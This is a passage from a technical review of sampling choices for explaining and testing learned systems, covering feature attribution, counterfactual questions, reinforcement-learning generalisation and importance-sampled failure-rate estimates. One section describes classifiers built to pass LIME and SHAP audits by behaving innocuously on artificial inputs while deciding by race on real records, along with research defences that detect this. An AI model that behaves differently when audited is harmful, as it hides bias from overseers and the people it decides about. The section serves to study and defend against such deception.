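Oh concludes that the samplers suit different questions and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends marginal sampling for debugging and for finding out how a model works, and conditional sampling for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed distribution. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl had already warned in their review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) that switching from ordinary to conditional permutation changes what the result means.

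*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) takes a stricter position, defining a feature's score as valid only if the distribution behind the data supports it. An explanation therefore may not use synthetic inputs from outside that distribution, which rules out the usual sampling version of Shapley values. It also rules out LIME, which adds random noise to a case, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Li and Ting argue that a model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive is irrelevant to most users.

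They intend the definition for people who want to understand a model on its operational data. They concede that LIME and Shapley sampling have a different objective, to understand behaviour across the whole input space, but they think it has few practical uses. The dispute is therefore mostly about what users need. Their argument is convincing for someone explaining routine decisions about applicants, but much less so for a safety engineer, who must also consider inputs that have not occurred yet.

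Staying within the data also has a drawback, as their own method, DFAX, shows. For each feature, DFAX estimates how common the case's value is among records that the classifier puts in the same class, and subtracts how common it is among the other records. It needs only the recorded predictions, so it never runs the classifier on a new input. Suppose a classifier checks only whether *x*₁ is above 0, with the same two correlated features as before. At the point (1, 1), with exact densities, *x*₁ scores 0.48 and *x*₂ scores almost as high, 0.40, even though the classifier ignores it.

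A method that uses only typical inputs cannot distinguish two functions that give the same outputs on all of those inputs, even if the functions use different features.

### Hiding a bias from an explanation

The opposite problem arises when an explanation relies on unlikely inputs, because a system's owner can hide bias by making the system behave well on those inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that based decisions on race or sex for realistic records but on an innocuous feature for inputs that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly run a model on artificial inputs, so their explanations described the innocuous behaviour, even though the classifiers still made biased decisions about the people in the data.

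The researchers used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. For the defendants, LIME ranked the innocuous feature first in every held-out case, although the classifier made exactly the same decisions on real records as the openly racist original. The disguise worked less often against SHAP, where race lost first place in 84% of cases when the disguise used one innocuous feature and in 67% when it used two. The SHAP version also matched the original's decisions for only 91% of the real defendants. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same data with nearly identical results.

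Uniform sampling would be open to the same trick, because with many features nearly all uniform draws look artificial.

One of several defences, proposed in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), replaces the artificial inputs with ones from a generator fitted to the training data, so that the model can less easily distinguish an audit from ordinary use. The title refers to the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions when they detected a test.

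*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) keeps the artificial inputs but checks the model's outputs on them. The auditor independently collects real records and compares the output for each artificial input with the outputs for the most similar real records. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model behaves differently when audited, and the same comparison can identify individual suspicious outputs. In the paper's experiments on real data, this method detected the deception and exposed the hidden features. Disagreement alone does not prove an intention to deceive, because a random forest that was not designed to deceive may also behave oddly in regions without data.

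Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score because the two methods fail under somewhat different conditions. The combined score identified the bias over a wider range of attacks than either method alone. But each attack targeted only LIME or only SHAP, and the researchers acknowledge that a fair comparison requires an attack designed for the combined score.

A perfect conditional sampler would defeat the disguise completely, because the model would receive only realistic inputs. But it would not show whether the model uses race. If *x*₂ in the earlier example stood for race, conditional Shapley values would give it a credit of 0.4 even though the model ignores it. An auditor could take that as a warning that *x*₁ may be a stand-in for race. To find out whether race itself affects the decision, the auditor would need marginal sampling and some check that the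 model doesn't behave differently on unrealistic inputs.

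## The what-if questions each kind of sampling can answer

Bayani and Mitsch also expected uniform sampling to "enable counter-factual reasoning". This claim is harder to judge than the one about showing more behaviour, because a question about what would have happened if something had been different can mean several things. Suppose the controller has just read a speed of 0.6 and a distance of 0.6, and did not brake hard. An engineer might ask about:

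- a changed input: what would the controller have commanded if the speed reading had been 0.9?
- a changed world: what would it have commanded if the car had been travelling at 0.9?
- a changed system: what would a controller with a different distance threshold have done with the same inputs?

These questions sound alike but need different evidence.

### A changed input

The engineer can answer the changed-input question by running *f* on a speed of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6. The distance is not below 0.5, so the controller still does not brake hard. One run is enough, and the result is the same whether the engineer found that pair in a log, drew it uniformly or made it up.

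Sampling helps when the engineer has no particular alternative in mind and wants to know whether any distance reading would have led to hard braking at a speed of 0.9. Ten uniform draws of the distance have only a 0.1% chance of missing such a reading, while ten draws from the typical distances of fast cars have a 94% chance. Marginal sampling, which draws from the typical distances of cars at all speeds, would do slightly better than uniform sampling because 60.1% of those distances are below 0.5. Both methods help here because they ignore the usual relation between speed and distance.

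Half the uniform draws lead to hard braking, which means that the controller brakes hard for 50% of the readings between the chosen limits. It does not mean that the controller would have had a 50% chance of braking hard, because any single reading either leads to hard braking or does not.

Fanoos's answers suggest where to look. In the hand-worked search for hard braking, the controller does not brake hard in a fifth of the candidate region, including at a speed of 0.78 and a distance of 0.4, so a user who cares about that input should run the network on it. A formal search, unlike a "usually" search, can also rule out some changes of input, because no input in a box it discarded would have produced hard braking.

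When the inputs are discrete, an analyst may not need to sample. *STACHE* (2025) explains the decisions of learned policies in discrete environments through an exact search of states made up of separate variables, so its explanations match the policy completely.

Bayani and Mitsch's claim therefore holds in a modest sense. Uniform sampling can turn up rare inputs that the user would not have thought to ask about, and running the network on them shows how it responds.

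### A changed world

If the car had been travelling at 0.9 instead of 0.6, its distance from the obstacle would probably have been different too. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and a car at speed 1 covers half the distance range in a second. At speed 0.6, the car covered 0.3 in the last second, so it started that second at a distance of 0.9 and is now at 0.6. At speed 0.9, it would have covered 0.45 and would now be at a distance of 0.45. The controller brakes hard at that speed and distance, but not when only the speed reading changes to 0.9.

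This calculation requires a rule for how speed affects distance, and neither the uniform nor the typical-input distribution contains one. The typical weights from the brake example fit two quite different accounts of driving:

- Drivers adjust their speed to the distance they see. If something forced every car to go fast, the distances at that moment would stay as they are, and the controller would brake hard in 60.1% of cases.
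- Drivers choose a speed and then keep a gap that suits it. If something forced every car to go fast, drivers would lengthen their gaps, and the controller would brake hard in 0.7% of cases.

Both accounts reproduce the four weights exactly, so no number of speed and distance records could distinguish them. The engineer would need an experiment or some other knowledge of how people drive. Uniform sampling gives 50%, which matches neither account.

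Bayani and Mitsch acknowledge that a user could model what happens after the controller's command and include that model in the system that Fanoos analyses. The user could then ask how the car responds on ice, as well as what braking signal the controller sends. But Fanoos would still sample speed and distance independently, so it would not show how the distance would have differed at another speed.

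### Altering an input as an intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. The average of *Y* given *X* = *x* describes the cases in which someone observes that *X* is *x*, while the average of *Y* given do(*X* = *x*) describes what happens when someone sets *X* to *x*.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this distinction to argue for marginal sampling. The original SHAP paper had defined a feature's contribution with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the software by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake, because the marginal averages had been the right ones all along. Their argument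 runs as follows:

1. Separate the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. Usually they are equal, but they need not be.
2. Those numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations between the true features.
3. To measure the effect of one number, set it to a chosen value and leave the others unaffected.
4. Setting a number by hand provides no evidence about the others, so draw them from their usual joint distribution without conditioning on the altered one.

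For two inputs, the result is

average of *Y* given do(*X*₁ = *x*₁) = average of *f*(*x*₁, *X*₂), with *X*₂ drawn from its overall distribution.

In the brake example, this average is the 60.1% that marginal sampling gives for a speed of 0.9. It combines the answers to many changed-input questions, one for each typical distance. It matches the changed-world answer only if the real distances would stay the same, as in the account where drivers adjust their speed to what they see. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about causes outside the computer.

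Their reasoning rules out conditional sampling for this purpose, but it is a weaker argument against uniform sampling, because setting the speed input by hand and averaging over uniformly drawn distances is also an intervention. The choice between marginal and uniform sampling depends on which set of inputs the average should describe. With three or more inputs, marginal sampling also preserves the relations among the inputs that the analyst leaves alone, while uniform sampling breaks those relations too.

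Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They used simulated Gaussian data with 3 and 10 features, and 10,299 records of human activity from smartphones, using four features at a time. Marginal sampling came closer to the correct attributions, but they calculated those with the same formula that gives marginal attributions in a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional attributions can depart from marginal ones, but the case for preferring marginal ones depends on their argument.

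The main objection, which Chen and colleagues also report, is that the altered input may describe an impossible situation. In Janzing and colleagues' own example, two binary features are always equal, but marginal sampling pairs a 1 with a 0 in half its draws.

The function still has an output for the mismatched pair, so the changed-input question has an answer. Whether the answer matters depends on whether the pair could reach the system. Suppose a car has two speed sensors that normally agree. If one fails, the controller receives a combination that matches no possible motion of the car, and an engineer would want to know how the controller responds. The double-pendulum model, however, computes the sine and cosine of each angle from a single reading. Even a faulty sensor could not send its network a mismatched pair, so there is little reason to test one.

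Researchers still disagree about how much causal knowledge an attribution needs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

### A changed system

Suppose an engineer considers raising the distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, so that the controller brakes hard earlier. The old and new controllers differ on 2% of the unit square, where the speed is above 0.8 and the distance is between 0.5 and 0.6. Uniform samples are good for finding that strip. To learn how often the controllers would differ on the road, the engineer can run the new one on logged inputs and count the disagreements.

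This replay shows what the new controller would command for each recorded input. It may not show what would have happened if the new controller had driven the car, because earlier braking would have changed the later inputs. In the following example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The log has five readings a second, and hard braking lowers the speed by 0.06 between readings.

| Reading | Logged speed and distance | Old controller brakes hard? | New controller on logged inputs | Speed and distance if the new controller drives | New controller when driving |
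|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.63 | no | no | 0.90, 0.63 | no |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.54 | no | yes | 0.90, 0.54 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.45 | yes | yes | 0.84, 0.45 | yes |
| 4 | 0.84, 0.36 | yes | yes | 0.78, 0.37 | no |
| 5 | 0.78, 0.28 | no | no | 0.78, 0.29 | no |

In the replay, the new controller brakes hard for three readings instead of two. If it drove the car, it would brake hard for two, but earlier. The replay is reliable through reading 2, where the controllers first disagree. After that, the logged inputs result from a decision the new controller would not have made.

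Replay works well if a system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. For example, when a program reads X-rays, its diagnosis of one patient does not alter the next patient's scan. Replaying logged conversations with a new language model has the same weakness as the brake example, because people's later messages depend on the earlier replies.

### States that a system does not visit

Through feedback, a system also influences its own typical inputs. A competent brake controller rarely receives a speed of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05, because it has usually slowed the car by then. A log of its driving therefore contains little evidence of how it would respond to those inputs.

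Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions for this. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and the agent's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. Witty and colleagues sort states by how the agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are those that the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it starts normally and follows its own policy.
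- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but the agent's own policy does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states that no policy reaches from the permitted starting points.

A state that is both fast and very near is off-policy for a good brake controller, which doesn't reach it, though a worse controller would. The pendulum simulator stops once the second segment falls too low, so states later in the fall are unreachable there, although a real pendulum could enter them.

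Typical inputs from the system's own logs are on-policy states. Uniform draws from a box can include all three kinds of state, along with impossible inputs that are not states. Witty and colleagues leave impossible inputs out of their definitions. They would not expect an agent that plays a video game from images to do well on random arrangements of pixels.

### Small changes to a video game

Witty and colleagues tested these distinctions on *Amidar*, an Atari game resembling *Pac-Man*. The player moves along a grid of lines and earns reward the first time it visits each line segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. They wrote their own version of the game, in which they could set the positions of the player and enemies and choose which of the 88 segments were already filled. They trained a deep Q-network for about 50 million actions. The network estimates the future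 reward of each action from the last four screen images.

They produced off-policy states by letting something other than the agent's policy control part of a game. In some tests, the agent took over from one of four human players or from a differently trained agent. In others, the agent played for a while, took 10 or 20 random actions and then resumed its normal policy.

Five kinds of changes to the board before play began produced unreachable states: removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, filling one to four segments, or starting the player in a random place away from the enemies.

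The agent performed badly after some very small changes. In one example, filling a single segment in advance cut its total reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left less of the level to complete. When segments were filled in advance or the start was random, the agent often stood still until an enemy reached it. It also consistently overestimated the reward it would get from off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors in the normal game were small and about as often too low as too high.

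The altered games might simply have been harder. To check this, the researchers trained a new agent on each version and compared its reward with that of the original agent in the normal game:

| Change to the game | Reward of an agent trained on that version |
|---|---|
| Added segment | 94% |
| Random start | 90% |
| Filled segments | 77% |
| Moved enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |

Difficulty therefore cannot explain most of the failure after random starts or filled segments. The comparison is much less useful for removed enemies, because even the agent trained on that version did poorly.

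An agent given more varied training, with 50 random actions at the start of each game, earned almost twice as much as the original from human starts and in all the unreachable-state tests. One explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that training on more of the reachable states makes an agent less likely to rely on accidental patterns, such as a background colour that happened to go with the right action. This can help even in states the agent could never have reached.

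These results support Bayani and Mitsch's wish to look beyond typical inputs, because the agent would have looked competent in a log of ordinary play. They do not show that a box is the best place to look, because the researchers made small, meaningful changes to the state of the game, while uniform draws over its pixels would almost never have produced a recognisable screen. The tests also answered changed-world questions, because the game's rules determined how everything else responded to each change.

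Later agents have the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations on Atari games. Many of them change the colours or simplify the rules, and people adapt to these changes easily. Both deep-learning agents and symbolic ones, which use explicit rules or concepts, largely failed to generalise to the variations.

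### Changing pixels and changing the game

Researchers explaining game-playing agents often fail to distinguish a changed input from a changed world. A saliency map is a heat map that marks the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's output. One way to make one is to blur or mask a small region of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes. This measures the effect of changing pixels in the input, but researchers have used such maps to make claims about objects and strategies in the game.

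Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three explanations themselves by changing a game's state and having its software draw the new screen, which kept the image consistent with the game's rules.

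One explanation concerned *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for these tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the gap and kept roughly the same strength. The highlight weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when the gap moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency pattern, so the highlight depended heavily on where the gap was.

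In *Amidar*, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it at similar intervals with a random number.
- They kept it fixed for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

They ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each change. The agent's reward fell by differing amounts, usually because it died earlier, so it had apparently learned to depend on the score shown on the screen. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so no one could have predicted from the maps alone which changes would reduce the reward most.

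The remaining test shows that observing a variable can give a different result from setting it. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one enemy's saliency tended to rise as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between saliency and distance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028, which chance could easily explain. They say that even ordinary play showed no correlation. That is too strong for this enemy, although consecutive frames are so alike that 1,000 of them are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent frames would be. Something else that varied during play, such as where on the board the enemy tended to be, could have produced the correlation seen in ordinary play.

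*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that saliency maps were still the most common approach among 54 works that explain an agent's actions, while only five methods used counterfactual states. Some of those five methods train a neural network to generate an altered screen on which the agent would act differently. These networks can also produce impossible inputs. In one example from *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent chooses to move left although Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the generated screen.

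Other researchers vary the actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for alternative action sequences that would have led to a better outcome, building on earlier work that capped the number of actions that could differ. For the brake controller, the engineer might ask whether braking one reading earlier would have prevented a collision. To answer that, the engineer has to know how the car and the road would have responded.

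In a simulator, the program supplies that knowledge, and researchers can restore an earlier state and change one thing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. These advantages of simulators may be the reason.

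## Estimating failure rates from both kinds of sample

A system's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives, so it has to be averaged over the typical-input distribution. But engineers can estimate it by running the system on other inputs, either uniform ones or ones chosen to provoke failures. They then correct the result with weights.

### The failure rate and the uniform share

Reliability engineers call the typical-input distribution the operational profile and credit it to John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to determine how people will use a program, so that testing can follow use. For a program with a limited set of functions, the profile is a list. Musa's slides for a course on the subject (1999) show part of one for a telephone system, where fax calls make up 15% of operations.

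A learned system with continuous inputs needs a density *p*(*x*) instead of a list. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use Musa's profile to define a classifier's failure rate. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on input *x* and 0 otherwise. Then

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*,

which is the probability that the next input in use causes a failure.

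Suppose the brake controller has a fault that makes it swerve in a tenth of the fast-and-near cell. The cell fills 10% of the square, so the uniform share of swerving is 1%. But only 0.1% of typical inputs fall in the cell, so if they are evenly spread within it, the failure rate on typical inputs is 0.01%. At ten readings a second, an estimate from the uniform share would be 360 swerve commands an hour, but the controller would give about four.

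The even spread matters because, under the mixture of town and motorway driving fitted earlier, most inputs in this cell lie close to its slow edge. If the controller swerved at speeds from 0.80 to 0.82, a tenth of the cell, the rate would be about 0.028%, compared with about 0.001% if it swerved over the equally wide range from 0.98 to 1.

### Dividing the input space into cells

One way to limit this problem is to use much smaller cells. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into *m* cells, estimate the failure rate λᵢ within each cell and the probability *p*ᵢ that a typical input falls there, and add up the products:

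λ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢλᵢ.

They demonstrate the method on a task from Siemens Mobility, in which a network assigns points in a unit square to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Find how close together two records with different labels can be. In this dataset the estimate was 0.004013, so the researchers used cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a grid of 250 by 250. Each cell should then have only one correct label.
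2. Estimate *p*ᵢ by fitting a kernel density to the records and multiplying its value at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016.
3. Decide the correct label for each cell, using the labels of any records inside it.
4. Draw points uniformly within the cell and take λᵢ to be the share that the network gets wrong.
5. Multiply each λᵢ by its *p*ᵢ and add the results.

The method therefore combines both kinds of sampling. It draws inputs uniformly within each cell and weights each cell by how likely typical inputs are to fall in it. Zhao and colleagues argue that inputs in the same cell are so close together that they differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can represent, but they say anyone making a safety case would have to justify this.

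Both factors are estimates, so the total is uncertain too. Writing E for an estimate and V for its variance, and assuming that all the errors are independent, they calculate

V(λ) = Σᵢ [E(λᵢ)² V(*p*ᵢ) + E(*p*ᵢ)² V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ) V(*p*ᵢ)].

Uncertainty about the profile matters most in cells where the network often fails, and uncertainty about failures matters most in cells where inputs often fall. Zhao and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify in practice. Their kernel has a width of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so if the estimated density is too high in one cell, it will probably be too high in neighbouring cells too. The formula ignores these shared errors, so it is likely to give too small a variance.

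Cells without records are a bigger difficulty because they have no labels. The researchers run the network on random points from each of these cells and treat its most common answer as correct. This works if the network is mostly right in every cell. If it is wrong throughout an empty cell, the researchers will treat the wrong answer as correct and count no failures there. For cells that contain records with different labels, they cautiously set λᵢ to 1.

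They applied the method to the Siemens data and to two artificial datasets, one with sparse records and one with dense records:

| Dataset | Error on test records | Average over cells, equal weights | Average over cells, profile weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% |

With equal weights, the average is the uniform failure share. In the Siemens data, weighting by the profile raises the average by 64%, because the boundary between the classes runs through the middle of the square, where both errors and typical inputs are concentrated. The brake controller showed the opposite pattern, so an engineer cannot assume that a uniform share is a safe overestimate.

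The test errors are harder to reconcile with the method. Zhao and colleagues assume that the records follow the profile, so the error on test records should also estimate λ. For the Siemens data, that error is nearly four times the weighted figure. They attribute the difference to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter its answer. The voting may also be a cause, since the gap is largest for the sparse dataset, which should have the most empty cells, and smallest for the dense one.

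The stated uncertainty is also too small to explain the gap. For the Siemens data, Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. They list a variance of 0.000004, but their formula gives that limit only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

### Too many cells

With 250 slices per axis, a system with seven inputs would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and divided up that smaller space. They did this for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They ranked the cells by their probability under the profile and tested only the top 170,000 for MNIST and the top 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20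 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

The profile made a large difference for MNIST, where the estimated failure rate was 3.7% with profile weights and 10.7% with equal weights. For CIFAR-10, the rates were 23.4% and 23.8%.

When testers test only the most likely cells, Zhao and colleagues suggest setting the failure rate in the rest either to 1, the worst case, or to the average of the tested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of typical use, assuming the worst case adds a percentage point to the estimate, which is far too much for a system that must fail less than once in 10,000 inputs. Using the average assumes that rare inputs are no more likely to cause failures than common ones.

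In a later paper, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the ranking with random selection. They pick *k* recorded inputs at random, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in a small region around each one, and average the results with weights *w*ᵢ from the fitted profile:

λ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢλᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ.

They calculate the uncertainty from the variation among the *k* regions, ignoring errors in the profile and in each λᵢ.

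As described, this procedure appears to count the profile twice. Common inputs already appear more often among the records, and the weighting then increases their share again. In the brake example, hard braking would make up 0.1% of records drawn at random, but weighting each record by its density would reduce that share to about 0.0008%. Dong and colleagues also report an equally weighted average as a uniform comparison, but if the records follow the profile, as they assume, that average is the better estimate of the failure rate.

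The paper also connects the rate to the safety of a whole machine. For an underwater inspection vehicle, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine into an accident. One branch runs from a misclassified object to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment it is inspecting. Engineers can use the tree to work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable misclassification rate.

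Dong and colleagues tested the assessment on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. For the ground robot, adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make the robot less reliable overall.

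### Weighting uniform samples

Importance weighting corrects each sample individually, so it needs no cells. Suppose the inputs come from a density *q* instead of the profile *p*. Multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves the failure rate unchanged:

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from *q*, in which each failure counts as *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its importance weight. With *n* draws, the estimate is

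λ̂ = (1/*n*) Σₖ *I*(*x*ₖ) *w*(*x*ₖ).

For uniform draws from the unit square, *q* is 1. If typical inputs are evenly spread within each of the four brake cells, the weight is the cell's typical probability divided by its area. This is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 for the fast and near cell and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the slow and near cell. If 10 of 1,000 uniform draws make the controller swerve, the estimate is 10 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.01%, which is the correct rate.

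The estimate is right on average for any *q* that can produce every failure that occurs in use. How much it varies depends on *q*:

V(λ̂) = (1/*n*) [∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*)²/*q*(*x*) d*x* − λ²].

We can compare uniform and typical-input sampling using two behaviours, hard braking and gentle braking. Hard braking fills the fast-and-near cell, and we assume that gentle braking fills the slow-and-near cell and happens nowhere else.

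| Behaviour | Frequency in use | Variance per typical draw | Variance per weighted uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.000009 |
| Gentle braking | 60% | 0.24 | 0.54 |

To reach the same precision, weighted uniform sampling needs about 1/111 as many draws as typical sampling for hard braking, but 2.25 times as many for gentle braking. When all the inputs that produce a behaviour have the same weight, uniform sampling is more efficient if that weight is below 1, meaning that those inputs make up a smaller share of typical use than of the input space.

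Uniform runs are also reusable. If a new estimate doubles the probability of fast-and-near inputs, the engineer can double their weight and recalculate the failure rate without running the controller again.

But the method requires the value of *p*(*x*) at every failure, which logged records alone do not provide. Any error in the density carries over into the estimate. With the earlier mixture, modeling town speeds with a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian would nearly quadruple the estimated frequency of hard braking, and extra runs would not show which estimate was right.

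### Twenty inputs

The advantage of uniform draws disappears when typical inputs occupy a tiny part of the box. Suppose a system has 20 inputs, and typical values are spread evenly over half of each axis. The typical region then fills 0.5²⁰ of the box's volume, about one part in a million. Each uniform draw inside that region has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other draw has a weight of zero.

A thousand uniform draws would have a 99.9% chance of including no typical input. The estimated failure rate would then be zero, however bad the system was. If the draws included one typical input and the system failed on it, the estimate would be 1,048,576 / 1,000, or about 1,049, although a failure rate cannot exceed 1. These large values balance the zeros, so the estimate is right on average, but it is useless. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of draws would keep the estimate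 from exceeding 1, but with only one typical input it could only be 0% or 100%.

If the system fails on 1% of typical inputs, an engineer could expect 100 failures in 10,000 typical draws. It would take about 10 billion uniform draws to see 100 failures on typical inputs.

Long simulations have a similar problem, even when each step has few inputs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) changes the distribution of scenarios step by step, so the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose each step's weight is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average squared weight of a run grows by a factor of 1.25 per step and reaches about 70,000 after 50 steps, so a few runs with huge weights would dominate the estimate. The paper also allows the engineer to change only the distribution of starting states, which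 avoids the product.

### Aiming the samples at failures

Typical sampling wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. In the same paper, a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot fails in about 0.036% of runs, so it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a failure rate λ with relative error ε requires roughly 1/(λε²) typical draws. Estimating the controller's 0.01% swerving rate with a relative standard error of 10% would therefore take about a million draws.

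The variance is zero if *q*(*x*) = *I*(*x*)*p*(*x*)/λ, because every draw is then a failure with weight λ, and a single draw gives the exact answer. But calculating that weight requires λ, the quantity being estimated. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions* (2026), which concerns failures in engineered structures, treats this ideal as a guide to choosing a search distribution, which should favour failures, especially the likely ones.

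O'Kelly and colleagues approach the ideal with the cross-entropy method. It needs a graded measure of danger, so that near misses can guide the search before it finds any failures:

1. Draw inputs from the current search distribution, starting with the typical one, and run the system.
2. Pick out the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1%.
3. Adjust the search distribution to make inputs like these more common, using importance weights so that likely dangers count for more than unlikely ones.
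4. Repeat these steps, then draw a fresh sample from the chosen search distribution and calculate the weighted failure rate.

For the swerving controller, suppose the search ends with half its draws typical and half spread evenly over the fast-and-near cell. All the swerves still share one weight, so we can work out how many draws each method needs for a standard error of 10%:

| Samples drawn from | Share that swerve | Weight of each swerve | Draws needed |
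|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 0.01% | 1 | 999,900 |
| The whole square, uniformly | 1% | 0.01 | 9,900 |
| The search distribution | 5% | 0.002 | 1,900 |

Taking every draw from the fast-and-near cell would reduce the number of draws to 900, but it would miss any failures in other cells. Suppose the controller also swerves on 0.1% of slow-and-far inputs. That cell has a typical weight of 0.25, so the true failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.035%. Sampling only the fast-and-near cell would still give an estimate of about 0.01%, with a small standard error.

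Keeping some typical draws in the mixture is a common precaution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the same kind of search to language models, calls this defensive sampling and uses it to keep the weights bounded. In the brake example, no weight can exceed 2, because the mixture's density is at least half the typical density everywhere. But 1,900 draws from this mixture would still have a 79% chance of missing the slow-and-far swerves, compared with 2% for the 9,900 uniform draws. Uniform sampling can therefore be a useful check on a search, at least when there are few inputs.

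Recent work tries to broaden the search and reduce the computation it requires. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds the search distribution from several components and pushes them apart so that they cover different kinds of failure. For systems that take a lot of computation to run, Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same runs to train a fast statistical model of the system and to shape the search distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator for control systems, with confidence limits guaranteed to hold for a finite number of samples.

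### Failure searches for cars and trucks

Engineers have applied these methods to automated vehicles for at least a decade. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) made dangerous lane changes more common in simulation and corrected for this with importance weights. O'Kelly and colleagues extended the approach to a complete driving system in a realistic simulator.

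Their test car shared about 2 km of a simulated California motorway with five other vehicles. The researchers trained networks on recordings of real traffic to imitate human drivers. The search could vary the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 network weights that controlled how the other five drove. With so many variables, importance weights become unstable, so the researchers kept the search distribution close to the typical one. The search learned to box in the test car and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

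A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that relied mainly on laser sensors.

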